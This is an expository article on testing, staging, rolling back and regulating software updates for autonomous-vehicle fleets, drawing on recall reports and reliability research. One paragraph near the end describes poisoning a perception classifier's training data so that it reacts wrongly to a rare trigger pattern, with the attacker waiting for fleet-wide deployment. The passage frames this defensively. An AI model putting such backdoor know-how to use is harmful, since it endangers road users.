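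Other industries accept similar arguments. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) mentions US rules under which a new medical device can qualify by being "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. With a retrained classifier, it is difficult to show that the change is limited, because any output may have changed.

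Even a small doubt about the new version can greatly raise its expected failure rate. Suppose the old version fails once in 1,000 demands, and an assessor is 99% sure that the new one is no worse. If nothing else is known, Littlewood and colleagues' formula gives an expected failure rate of up to 1.1%, 11 times the old rate. Almost all of this comes from the 1% doubt, which allows for a new version that fails every time. A few tests without failures would make that extreme case very unlikely, but subtler faults take longer to rule out.

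### A cautious middle way

Strigini, Bishop, Zhao and their colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) for this problem. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires the assessor to give a probability for every possible failure rate before testing. CBI needs only a few statements the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the car meets its design goal". It then finds the most pessimistic set of probabilities that agrees with those statements and updates it with the test results.

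In Zhao and colleagues' 2020 example, the assessor is 90% sure that version A is 100 times as safe as a human driver, and wants to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as one. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is the probability that the car is slightly less safe than a human driver. The odds then have to rise from 9:1 to 19:1, which takes 69 million fatality-free miles. An assessor who starts out only 10% sure needs 476 million, more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

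Version B then replaces A, which has driven 69 million fatality-free miles. The number of new miles that B needs depends on how sure the assessor is that B is no worse than A:

| Confidence that B is no worse | New fatality-free miles needed |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80%, B counterintuitively needs more miles than A did, because the assessor is 90% confident that A meets the design goal but has only the weaker claim that B is probably no worse than A. If the assessor has independent reasons to trust B's design, the calculation should include those too.

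Another strange result is that, beyond a certain point, more clean miles for version A can reduce confidence in B. If A turns out to be almost perfect, B can be only slightly better, so the pessimistic calculation gives more weight to the possibility that B is worse.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues removed this effect in 2022 with a stronger assumption, "unconditional improvement". The assessor's confidence that B is no worse must now hold whatever A's true failure rate is. Clean experience with A then never counts against B. If A's record is very long, and the design goal is far stricter than the claim, the confidence in B is at least:

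φ / (φ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

Here φ is the confidence that B is no worse, p is the failure rate that B must stay below, and n is the number of clean encounters with B. For 95% confidence that B's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, B needs about 750 clean encounters if φ is 0.9, about 1,560 if φ is 0.8, and none if φ is 0.95. Without new tests, the confidence cannot exceed φ, however long the old record is.

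The argument therefore depends on whether φ is justified. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues' clearest case is a new version that adds an independent safety monitor to the old one, so it should fail only where the old one would also have failed. A retrained classifier doesn't have this property, because it can produce negative flips. An operator could estimate φ from its history of updates, but that takes many updates. If none of its last 20 made the fleet less safe, up to about 15% of its updates could still be harmful by the 3/n rule, so this record wouldn't justify a φ of 0.95.

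Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) found in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* that old evidence gave only modest help. Their example was a car that had driven through the winter and was about to drive in summer. For this car, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced about 120 clean summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios, the winter evidence raised the confidence from 84% to about 90% and could not raise it much further. The study kept the software the same and left updates to future work.

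These calculations assume that the failure rate is constant within each version and that the trials are independent. The examples also assume that neither version has any recorded failures. Version 11 has failures on sweepers, so the method could apply only to other parts of its driving. The logs must also separate missed hazards from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad found that without this separation, even a deliberately cautious calculation can be dangerously optimistic.

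I think CBI is most useful as a check on the industry's answer.

The method requires the operator to state how sure it is that an update does no harm, and uses that figure to work out how much testing is needed. Bishop and colleagues have applied the same method to gradual deployment. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) summarises their view that operators will inevitably start with limited evidence and gain confidence through driving, so they should limit the risk at each step.

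### Revising the safety case

The test results go into the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An update can weaken parts of this argument that seem unrelated to the repair, so engineers start with a change-impact analysis, which traces the change through the system and lists the claims that need new evidence. For example, adding the category "road sweeper" affects the claims about recognising vehicles, about computing time, and about the prediction software, which now receives a category it has never handled.

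*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for an assessment of an update's impact and risk, a plan for repeating tests, and an updated and approved safety case. It also notes that several versions may be on the road during a phased deployment, so the operator has to check that they interact safely.

Some claims can turn out to be false only after release. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity with a threshold. If the quantity crosses the threshold, a claim may be false. For sweepers, the quantity could be the share that the car still labels as parked when it is 20 metres away from them.

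*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) divides the life cycle of a safety argument into three phases. In baselining, the team chooses a general template. In evolution, it adapts the template to the actual vehicle and its ODD, adding and removing claims as the design develops. In continuous maintenance, after deployment, it monitors the SPIs and revises the argument when necessary.

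Their example is an automated truck that must not drive in heavy snow. The argument claims that the truck can detect such snow, and the SPI is the share of heavy snowfalls that it misses. If the SPI exceeds its threshold, the team looks for the cause, which can lead to three kinds of revision:

- The team recalibrates the threshold or the assumptions behind it, if those were wrong.
- It changes the structure of the argument, for instance because it has narrowed the ODD or added a sensor.
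- It corrects the template, if the template lacked a claim that every such vehicle needs.

Recalibrating a threshold is sometimes right, especially early on, when the first thresholds are partly guesses. But it is the easiest response, and an operator could keep raising a threshold until the breaches stop. Requiring approval from someone outside the development team would make this harder.

Three documents set out much of what a safety case should cover. None of them gives a number of test miles that would settle the matter:

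- UL 4600 is a US standard for autonomous products. Developers must validate a safety case before deployment, then collect data and keep the case up to date. Philip Koopman, who wrote the original proposal for the standard, told AutoVision News that it does not prescribe a process for doing so.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as a working camera and classifier that mistake a sweeper for a parked car. It also requires manufacturers to keep the risk acceptable once the vehicles are in use.
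- AMLAS is guidance on machine-learned components. It builds the argument in stages, from safety requirements through data and training to verification and deployment, and each stage supplies evidence for part of the argument.

After the sweeper incident, ISO 21448 would direct attention to the classifier's limitation, AMLAS to the missing category and the data, and UL 4600 to whether the whole safety case still holds.

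### A release decision

In this invented example, the operator must decide whether to release version 12. The fleet meets 30 sweepers a week, and version 11 mislabels 20 of them as parked cars. The operator estimates that one in 400 of these errors leads to a collision, which gives 0.05 collisions a week.

The team set its criteria before it saw any results, because it is tempting to explain away a bad result afterwards. A result between "pass" and "stop" goes to a review:

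| Test | Pass | Stop | Version 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out sweepers, 200 clips | At least 180 right | Under 160 right | 188 right |
| Incident library | All repairs hold | A serious incident returns | All hold |
| New errors on pedestrians and school buses | None | Any that changes the car's path | None |
| Reactive simulation, 2,000 scenarios | No more collisions than version 11 | At least 5 more | 1 fewer |
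| Car's computer | No late outputs | Any late output that affects braking | None |
| Sweepers in two weeks of shadow mode | At least 54 of 60 right | Under 48 right | 58 right |
| Parked vans labelled "working" in shadow mode | Under 1 in 1,000 | Over 1 in 200 | 1 in 400 |

Version 12 got two of 60 sweepers wrong, which puts the upper bound on its error rate at about 10%. That is far above 1 in 1,000, but version 11 gets two-thirds of the sweepers wrong, so version 12 is clearly better at the task it was meant to improve.

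The van error needs a review. It makes a car wait behind an empty van until the car or a remote adviser works out what to do, which is annoying but rarely dangerous. The team could retrain and retest the classifier in three weeks, but keeping version 11 for that long would lead to about 0.14 extra collisions. The retrained classifier would also be a new version, so the operator would again have to assess how much of version 12's evidence applied to it.

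The operator could instead spend the three weeks looking for hidden faults in version 12. Suppose there is a 5% chance that version 12 has a serious fault that the tests missed, and that such a fault would cause two collisions before the operator noticed and returned to version 11. Releasing now would then cause 0.1 collisions on average. Even if three weeks of testing found every such fault, it would prevent fewer collisions than the delay would cause.

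If the operator temporarily keeps its cars off streets that are due for sweeping, and so avoids 80% of the encounters, the three-week delay leads to only about 0.03 collisions. More testing is then worthwhile if it has at least a 30% chance of finding a hidden fault if there is one.

The severity of the collisions matters too. Hitting a sweeper at low speed may only damage the car, whereas a hidden fault could injure a pedestrian. If the operator counts a collision from a hidden fault as ten times as bad, the expected harm from releasing now rises from 0.1 to 1. Three more weeks of testing are then worthwhile even without the restriction, if they would find at least one in seven hidden faults. With the restriction, finding one in 35 would be enough, so this operator should restrict the routes and keep testing.

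## How one mistake reaches every vehicle, and how staged release limits it

Version 12 may still have a fault that three more weeks of testing won't find, and every car that installs it will have the same fault. When several units fail together because they share a fault, it is called a common-cause failure.

A fault shared across a fleet can cause the same average number of failures as faults in individual drivers, but concentrate them in a few bad updates. Suppose 3,000 human drivers each meet a certain situation once every two days, and 1% of them misunderstand it and get it wrong every time. Those 30 drivers cause 15 failures a day. Now suppose 3,000 self-driving cars running the same software meet the situation equally often, and each update has a 1% chance of containing the same misconception. The long-run average is also 15 failures a day, but 99 updates in 100 cause none and the other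 causes 1,500 a day.

Human drivers share some errors, such as those caused by a badly designed junction. But they differ in experience and attention, and a driver who sees the car in front make a mistake may avoid repeating it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on AI forecasting, credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the opposite case, algorithmic monoculture. If many institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated.

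Cars with identical software behave differently because their sensors register different things. Software that fails 1% of the time often does so whenever conditions fall within some narrow range, such as low sun behind a boxy vehicle. If a second car arrives before those conditions change, it will probably fail too. For example, The Washington Times (2026) reported that seven Waymo cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay area on one day in May 2026.

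### Two cars and one tow truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was wrongly driving straight along a turn lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. A Waymo car in that lane came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

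Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software could wrongly predict the movement of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle instead of following in line behind the tow truck. All 444 cars in the recall had this software. Waymo called such encounters "exceptionally rare", which is plausible, but after the first collision the towed pickup was still at the same angle on a road that other Waymo cars used. If each car had independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of misjudging it, the chance of two collisions in a row would have been one in a million. Since both cars ran the same software, the second collision was much less surprising.

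No update could have arrived in those few minutes. Waymo could have prevented the second collision only by keeping its other cars away from the tow truck, and for that someone would have had to understand the significance of the first collision immediately. Waymo (2024) reports that it told the police about both collisions the same day. It began installing a fix nine days later and finished on 12 January, 32 days after the collisions.

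### A collision in the wrong category

Cruise's cars had software that classified collisions. After a collision, the car either stayed where it was or pulled over out of traffic, depending on the location and severity of the impact and who was involved. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard and steered right, but still hit the pedestrian. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software then wrongly classified this as a collision from the side. After stopping, the car tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian forward.

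Pulling over is often sensible after a side collision, so the planned response would have been reasonable if the label had been correct. Cruise found the same subsystem in 950 units. The affected software dated back to October 2021, so the error may have been in the fleet for two years before this collision exposed it.

Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to find out how often the problem could recur. It estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would take 1,000 years to drive 10 million miles. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), and at that rate would cover the same distance in about five weeks.

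NHTSA used similar reasoning after a media report about one Waymo car that drove around a stopped school bus. The agency thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened, given the fleet's mileage and the agency's discussions with Waymo.

### Releasing to part of the fleet

Suppose a fleet has 3,000 vehicles, each of which meets a certain situation 0.5 times a day, and an update gets it wrong 1% of the time:

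3,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 15 failures a day

If the operator needs 30 days to discover the fault, the fleet fails 450 times before anyone starts to fix it. In a staged release, the operator sends the update to a small part of the fleet and widens the release only if the results are acceptable. With 5% of the fleet, or 150 vehicles, a week produces 525 encounters. The chance of at least one failure in n encounters, if each fails with probability p, is:

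1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of the fleet, for one week | Encounters | Average failures at a 1% rate | Chance of at least one failure at 1% | Chance of at least one failure at 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 105 | 1 | 65% | 10% |
| 5% | 525 | 5 | 99.5% | 41% |
| 25% | 2,625 | 26 | Nearly 100% | 93% |
| 100% | 10,500 | 105 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

If the failure rate is 1%, releasing the update to 5% of the fleet will almost certainly produce at least one failure during that stage. At a rate of 0.1%, the stage will probably produce none, and the whole fleet will then have an average of 1.5 failures a day after full release.

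Someone also has to notice the failure, and a car that passes a school bus smoothly may not set off any of the triggers described earlier. If the operator notices only one failure in five, the chance that a 5% stage reveals the fault within a week falls from 99.5% to about 65% at the higher rate, and from 41% to about 10% at the lower one.

A stage that ends before the operator can discover the fault gives little protection. Suppose the fault still takes 30 days to discover, and the operator widens the release from 5% of the fleet to every vehicle after a quiet first week. About five failures occur in the first week and 345 in the remaining 23 days, for a total of about 350, compared with 450 without staging. If the operator stays at 5% for the full 30 days, the total is about 23.

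A stage without failures limits how often the update is likely to fail in the next one. By the 3/n rule, 525 encounters without a failure give an upper bound of about 0.57% on the failure rate, so the whole fleet could still fail nearly nine times a day. Another week without failures at 25% of the fleet lowers the bound to about 0.1%, or 1.4 failures a day across the whole fleet. It therefore makes sense to widen a release in several steps, such as 1%, 5%, 25% and 100%, rather than jump from 5% to the whole fleet.

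Each stage of a release also leaves the rest of the fleet with the old fault for longer, so an operator correcting a dangerous error can reasonably roll out the update faster than one making the ride smoother.

Some faults are too rare to appear during any practical release stage. If Cruise's cars had driven as much as Waymo's, about 1,000 miles a week each, 5% of its fleet would have covered roughly 48,000 miles a week. Even at one dangerous collision every 10 million miles, the stage would have lasted four years on average before one occurred. Staged release could not have replaced the archive searches and simulation Cruise needed to estimate the risk.

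### Where to start, and when to stop

The figure of 525 encounters assumes that the 150 cars meet the situation as often as the rest of the fleet. If all of them drive in a dry suburb where the city rarely sends sweepers, a week without incidents gives almost no information about sweepers. An operator could start on slow, familiar streets, where a failure would probably do little harm, and then add the places the update was meant to help with.

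Spreading the updated cars across each city also makes it less likely that several of them will meet the same hazard. If an update causes a car to misjudge a particular tow truck, and only 5% of the cars nearby have that update, the next car to come along will usually have the old version. If the operator chooses which cars to update at random, it can also compare them fairly with the rest, since both groups drive in the same traffic and weather.

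The team should write its stop rules in advance, like its release criteria. A single serious event, such as a collision that the new software caused, should stop the release. For less serious failures, the rule has to allow for chance. Suppose the old version fails in 0.2% of encounters, or about once in 525 encounters. If the new version is no worse, a rule that stops the release at three failures in 525 encounters will stop it unnecessarily about 9% of the time. If the new version fails in 1% of encounters, the same rule will stop it about 89% of the time. Waiting for a fourth failure reduces unnecessary stops to about 2%, but also reduces the chance of stopping the worse version to 77%.

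If a release has ten such measures, each with a 2% chance of causing an unnecessary stop, the chance of at least one unnecessary stop is about 18%, assuming the measures are independent. After a few unnecessary stops, managers may start to ignore the stopping rules. One remedy is to pause the release automatically when a limit is breached, and to require someone outside the development team to approve resuming it.

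### Tesla's weekend withdrawal

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new software to early-access users of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a driver-assistance system that does not make the car autonomous. The release was version 10.3 (Claims Journal, 2021). The next morning, owners began to report false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking.

Tesla acted within hours, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). It cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored the nearest available earlier software, or did both. By evening, its engineers had reproduced the fault and written a correction. They tested it overnight and began releasing it on Monday morning. The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla received 39 reports from owners and knew of no crashes.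 The first version of the filing shows that all but 17 of the cars then listed had the corrected software by 29 October.

The problem started when two chips in the car lost contact with each other as it woke from a low-power mode. The networks that process video then ran irregularly and calculated negative speeds for other vehicles, so the car braked to avoid collisions that weren't about to happen. Retraining would not have fixed this, because the cause was not a wrong label. A hardware test could have revealed the fault, but only if it included waking the car from that mode.

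The early-access group was itself a small part of Tesla's customers, but the release seems to have reached much of the group in one night. The 39 reports were about one for every 300 cars. If Tesla had started with 5% of the group, or 586 cars, it would have received two reports on average, with about an 86% chance of at least one. Waiting two days before releasing the update to the rest would probably have spared about 11,000 drivers the fault, if someone had taken one or two strange complaints seriously.

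### Why going back can be unsafe

Returning a fleet to the previous version, called a rollback, removes the update's new faults but brings back every fault that the update had repaired. If the operator withdraws version 12 because it labels too many parked vans as working vehicles, the cars will again mislabel two-thirds of the sweepers they meet. Tesla's temporary measure of turning off automatic emergency braking had a similar drawback, because it stopped the cars from braking automatically for real collisions as well as false ones.

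The old software may also no longer work with the rest of the system. The operator may have since changed the map format or added a category that version 11 cannot use. If the operator opened new streets to the fleet because version 12 could handle them, it has to close them before the rollback. Cars that have no connection or are carrying passengers may not be able to change versions straight away.

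An operator can prepare for this by testing the rollback as part of the release. It can store the old version on each car, check that the old version works with the current map, and list the streets where the cars may not drive after a rollback. It can also build the update so that engineers can switch off one new function alone, but it has to test the update with that function off too.

During a staged release or a rollback, cars in the same fleet run different software. Two cars that meet at a narrow junction may follow different rules about who goes first, and remote staff may see different labels for the same object. Waymo's fleet ran mixed software for about three weeks after the tow-truck collisions. Maps also have versions, so three software versions and four map versions give 12 possible combinations. The telephone-pole crash in Phoenix depended on a particular combination of software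 and map. An operator can limit the problem by allowing only combinations it has tested and by finishing one release before starting the next.

### Restricting the service

When the operator has no safe version to install, it can restrict where and when the cars drive. The restriction can take effect within minutes and needs no retraining. In the earlier example, keeping the cars away from 80% of the encounters cuts failures from 15 to three a day, or from 450 to 90 over a month.

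Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a remedy for flooded roads, according to NHTSA (2026). The location of a badly towed pickup is much harder to predict than that of a flooded road, so an operator that considered it a serious danger might have to stop a large part of its service. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet on 26 October 2023, partly because of its new risk estimate and partly because of a recent decision by California's motor-vehicle department. It installed the corrected software on its supervised test cars first and promised to install it on the driverless cars before they returned to service. More recently, Waymo stopped driving on US freeways while it worked on a remedy for closed lanes, after California barred its cars from the state's freeways, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes,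 manual traffic control*.

Stopping many cars at once can itself be dangerous. In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog developed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over, and returned them to their depots in waves.

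This was a common-cause failure in which each car's caution was reasonable by itself. Such a problem could easily go unnoticed in a small release stage. Suppose 1,000 cars each need a two-minute answer once every ten hours. That is 100 requests an hour, enough to keep about three people busy. If a blackout raises the rate to three requests per car per hour, the work requires 100 people. In a release stage covering 5% of the fleet, the same blackout would produce only enough requests for five people, and nobody would see a backlog. The operator has to test the load on its remote staff separately, for instance in a simulation of the whole fleet.

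Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. He says this is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. He also wants a minimum standard for a safe stop, since a car that waits in an active lane may create a new hazard.

### Would different software help?

An operator could also help prevent shared mistakes by installing three separately developed classifiers in each car and using the majority answer. If each classifier fails on one case in 1,000 and the failures are independent, any given pair fails together on one case in a million.

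*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every version passed 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

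Based on the published statistics, more than one program would have failed on about 126 of the million tests if the failures had been independent. In fact, more than one failed on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of them. Programs from different universities also failed together, so the shared failures weren't just the result of one teacher's habits. Several students made the same geometry mistakes, such as forgetting that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

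This can happen without any copying, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 1% of cases are hard, and each program gets a random tenth of those wrong and everything else right. Each program still fails on one case in 1,000. But two of them fail together on one case in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Knight and Leveson warned that they had tested only one small problem, and that their result didn't mean the method never works. Some of the method's supporters criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

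Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They collected 48 working programs, written by various AI systems in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on the same test in 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected. Changing the language or the AI system didn't remove the shared errors. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

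Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. That program alone accounted for more than half of all single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average falls to about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. For a fleet, voting should therefore protect well against one badly trained classifier, but less well against an error that all the classifiers learned.

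Classifiers can have even more causes of error in common than programs do. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found substantial correlations between different models' errors, especially when the models used similar algorithms, the same training data or the same underlying large model. If no recording in the archive contains a sweeper, none of three classifiers trained on it will have learned to recognize one. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) makes this point mathematically and concludes that learning "cannot, in general, manufacture independence from missing information". In the paper's mathematical model, training more classifiers on the same incomplete data can't reduce the error they share, though more data can.

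Even separate companies may find the same things difficult. Earlier in 2023, Cruise had to correct software that could mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). Waymo's problem with the towed pickup also involved a vehicle that did not move as one rigid body. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit Knight and Leveson's explanation.

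An independent checking channel is more promising if it does a different job from the classifier. For example, a simple program could use lidar to detect anything solid in the car's path and brake if it is too close, whatever its category. That program could stop the car for the sweeper even if every classifier labeled it a parked car. The two channels would still share the car's brakes, and perhaps its lidar, so a dirty sensor could disable both.

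A checking channel also needs a safe response when the two channels disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system in Gothenburg that ran two programs and switched the signals to red whenever their results differed. Trains can usually wait at a red signal, but a car on a fast road can't always brake safely, as Tesla's false alarms showed. An overly sensitive checker therefore creates its own common-cause failure.

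The operator also can't multiply two programs' small failure rates and use the result in its safety case, because that assumes the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. By the 3/n rule, confirming a joint failure rate of one in a million would take about 3 million clean cases, the same number needed to confirm that rate for a single program.

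An operator could also run one classifier in half its cars and a different one in the other half. The average number of failures would stay about the same, but a fault in one classifier would affect only half the fleet. The operator would have to test and maintain both classifiers, and evidence about each would accumulate half as fast. Most operators would probably do better to spend the money on an independent braking check and slower releases.

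### Errors that come back through the data

A wrong automatic label can also spread from one version to the next. If reviewers miss it, the team may train the next offline model partly on it, and that model repeats the error with more confidence. Comparing the new version with the old one during a staged release won't reveal the error, because both versions make it.

To break this loop, the team can keep its hand-labelled test clips free of automatic labels. It can also record which labels each offline model was trained on, so that when it finds one wrong sweeper label, it can trace the others that resulted from it.

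An attacker could cause similar errors deliberately by poisoning the data, or planting misleading examples in it. These might come from altered uploads from a hacked car, a compromised labelling contractor, or strange scenes staged in the street. If the examples make the classifier worse in general, ordinary tests have a good chance of revealing the problem. Examples that teach the classifier to react wrongly to one unusual pattern are harder to detect, because the test recordings are unlikely to contain that pattern. An attacker could also wait to use the pattern until the update has reached the whole fleet.

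A few false clips can matter even among millions of real ones, because triggers deliberately select rare events. If the team has only 50 clips of sweepers, five false ones would make up a tenth of the examples. Operators can reduce the risk by checking that each upload comes from a genuine car with unaltered software, and by limiting how many examples of a rare category come from one vehicle or place. If a source looks suspicious, engineers can retrain the classifier without its clips and compare the two versions.

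## What regulators require when road-vehicle software changes

Even after testing an update and planning a staged release, an operator may still need permission to send it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator acts afterwards if a vehicle turns out to be unsafe. In the European Union, Britain and Japan, manufacturers need type approval, which means an authority examines a representative vehicle and its documents before they may sell others like it. China also requires permission before sale, under its own rules.

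### Releasing first and reporting afterwards

In the United States, manufacturers do not need federal approval for a vehicle's software before sale or for later updates. Their vehicles must meet federal safety standards, but these mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and none includes a test of whether a classifier recognises a road sweeper.

The company's main duty begins when it finds a safety defect. Under 49 CFR Part 573, the federal rule on defect reports, it must tell NHTSA about the defect within five working days of deciding that it exists. So a company that spends three weeks working out why its car misjudged a sweeper is not necessarily late, although NHTSA can argue that it should have decided sooner. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall itself.

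A manufacturer can repair its cars before it reports a defect, but it must still file the report even if every car has already been repaired, as in the telephone-pole recall. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo, shows that every affected car had an interim update by 20 April 2026, 11 days before Waymo filed its report. Waymo was still developing the final remedy, so NHTSA told it to describe that later in an amended report. The letter also lists the paperwork that follows a recall: notices to owners, eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones.

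NHTSA can open a recall query if it doubts that a recall was adequate, for example because the company may have recalled too few vehicles, acted too late or chosen a remedy that doesn't work. A remedy is hard to judge when it is a retrained classifier. An inspector can look at a replaced brake hose, but to find out whether cars now recognise sweepers, NHTSA needs the company's test results and its records of encounters since the update. If the remedy has failed, NHTSA can press for another recall.

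NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* sets separate rules for reporting crashes. It covers automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. NHTSA issued the current version on 24 April 2025, and it took effect on 16 June. Companies must report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital, within five days, and less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly.

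In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, NHTSA asked in 2026 for approval to reinstate this data collection, with modifications, for three years. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports continuing the collection but objects that companies can redact potentially critical details. The order also does not cover near misses, so NHTSA may not learn that a car stopped half a metre short of a sweeper unless the company later reports a defect.

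### Deciding whether an update affects the approval

A type approval applies to the vehicle that the authority examined, and a software update can make the vehicle differ from the one examined. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which came into force on 22 January 2021, is meant to make sure that a vehicle's software "is and stays compliant" with its approval, according to Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis.

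Most of the regulation concerns the manufacturer's procedures. A manufacturer needs a software update management system, which covers how it identifies software versions, checks which vehicles can take an update, tests the update and keeps records. The Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, audits this system and interviews people involved (*Cyber Security and Software Updating*). The vehicle also has to handle updates safely. For example, the certification company UL says that if an update fails or is interrupted, the manufacturer must be able to restore the previous state.

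Before each update, the manufacturer must determine whether the change affects anything the authority approved. It checks whether the descriptions in the approval documents are still correct, whether the original test results still apply to the updated vehicle, and whether the update adds or alters a function that the approval covers. If nothing relevant has changed, the manufacturer records its reasoning and can release the update without asking the authority. Otherwise, it needs an extension of the approval or a new approval before release.

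The regulation links software to approvals through an identifier, the RXSWIN ("Regulation X Software Identification Number"), where X is the number of the regulation concerned. A car can have one RXSWIN for steering and another for automated driving. The manufacturer defines each RXSWIN and must change it when a software change leads to an extended or new approval.

Unlike an ordinary version number, an RXSWIN can stay the same when the software changes. If versions 11 and 12 both fit the existing approval, they can have the same RXSWIN, so an inspector needs the manufacturer's records to tell which one a car was running.

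The Vehicle Certification Agency names ISO 24089 as the closest standard to Regulation 156. Published in 2023, ISO 24089 sets out how an organisation should prepare update packages, check that they suit the target vehicles and manage an update campaign. It can help a company avoid sending an update to cars with the wrong computer, but it sets no target for how many sweepers the updated software should recognise.

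The three questions suit conventional software better than a retrained classifier. If an engineer changes the timing of an indicator light, the company can usually list the functions that might change. After a classifier is retrained on sweepers, any of its outputs may change, including its response to a pedestrian. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that the car still performs the approved function of recognising road users, only more accurately. An authority could reply that its old test results came from a different model and no longer prove anything about this one. Regulation 156 doesn't settle this disagreement.

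### Rules for automated driving in Europe and at the UN

The EU applies Regulation 156 to self-driving cars through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The rules cover fully automated vehicles that operate in a set area, travel between fixed points or park themselves. The vehicle must detect and respond to other vehicles, pedestrians, road works and obstacles, so a classifier contributes to what the authority approves.

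As adopted in 2022, the text contains little about retraining. The system must support software updates, and the manufacturer complies with Regulation 156 to show that its procedures work. The manufacturer must also have processes for keeping the vehicle safe over its lifetime, including when "new traffic scenarios" appear. That requirement seems to cover our sweeper, though the text doesn't specify how quickly the manufacturer must respond or how much it must retest.

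The vehicle has to record events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and failures, along with either the RXSWIN or the software versions in use. An operator that wants to learn from incidents should record the versions, since the RXSWIN alone may not identify the classifier.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended these rules. The change took effect on 24 March 2026 and removed the limit on how many vehicles a manufacturer can have approved for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

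A broader UN regulation on automated driving is close to taking effect. Government delegates backed it in Geneva in June 2026, but it was still a draft when the United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July. It will be adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of those countries object. It would then become Regulation 185, and the countries that apply it would recognise one another's approvals.

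Delegates in Geneva also adopted a parallel document, Global Technical Regulation 26. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by Autocrypt, a company that sells vehicle security products, explains that countries can put the regulation into national law through either type approval or self-certification. The US could therefore adopt the regulation's technical requirements without having to approve vehicles before they are sold.

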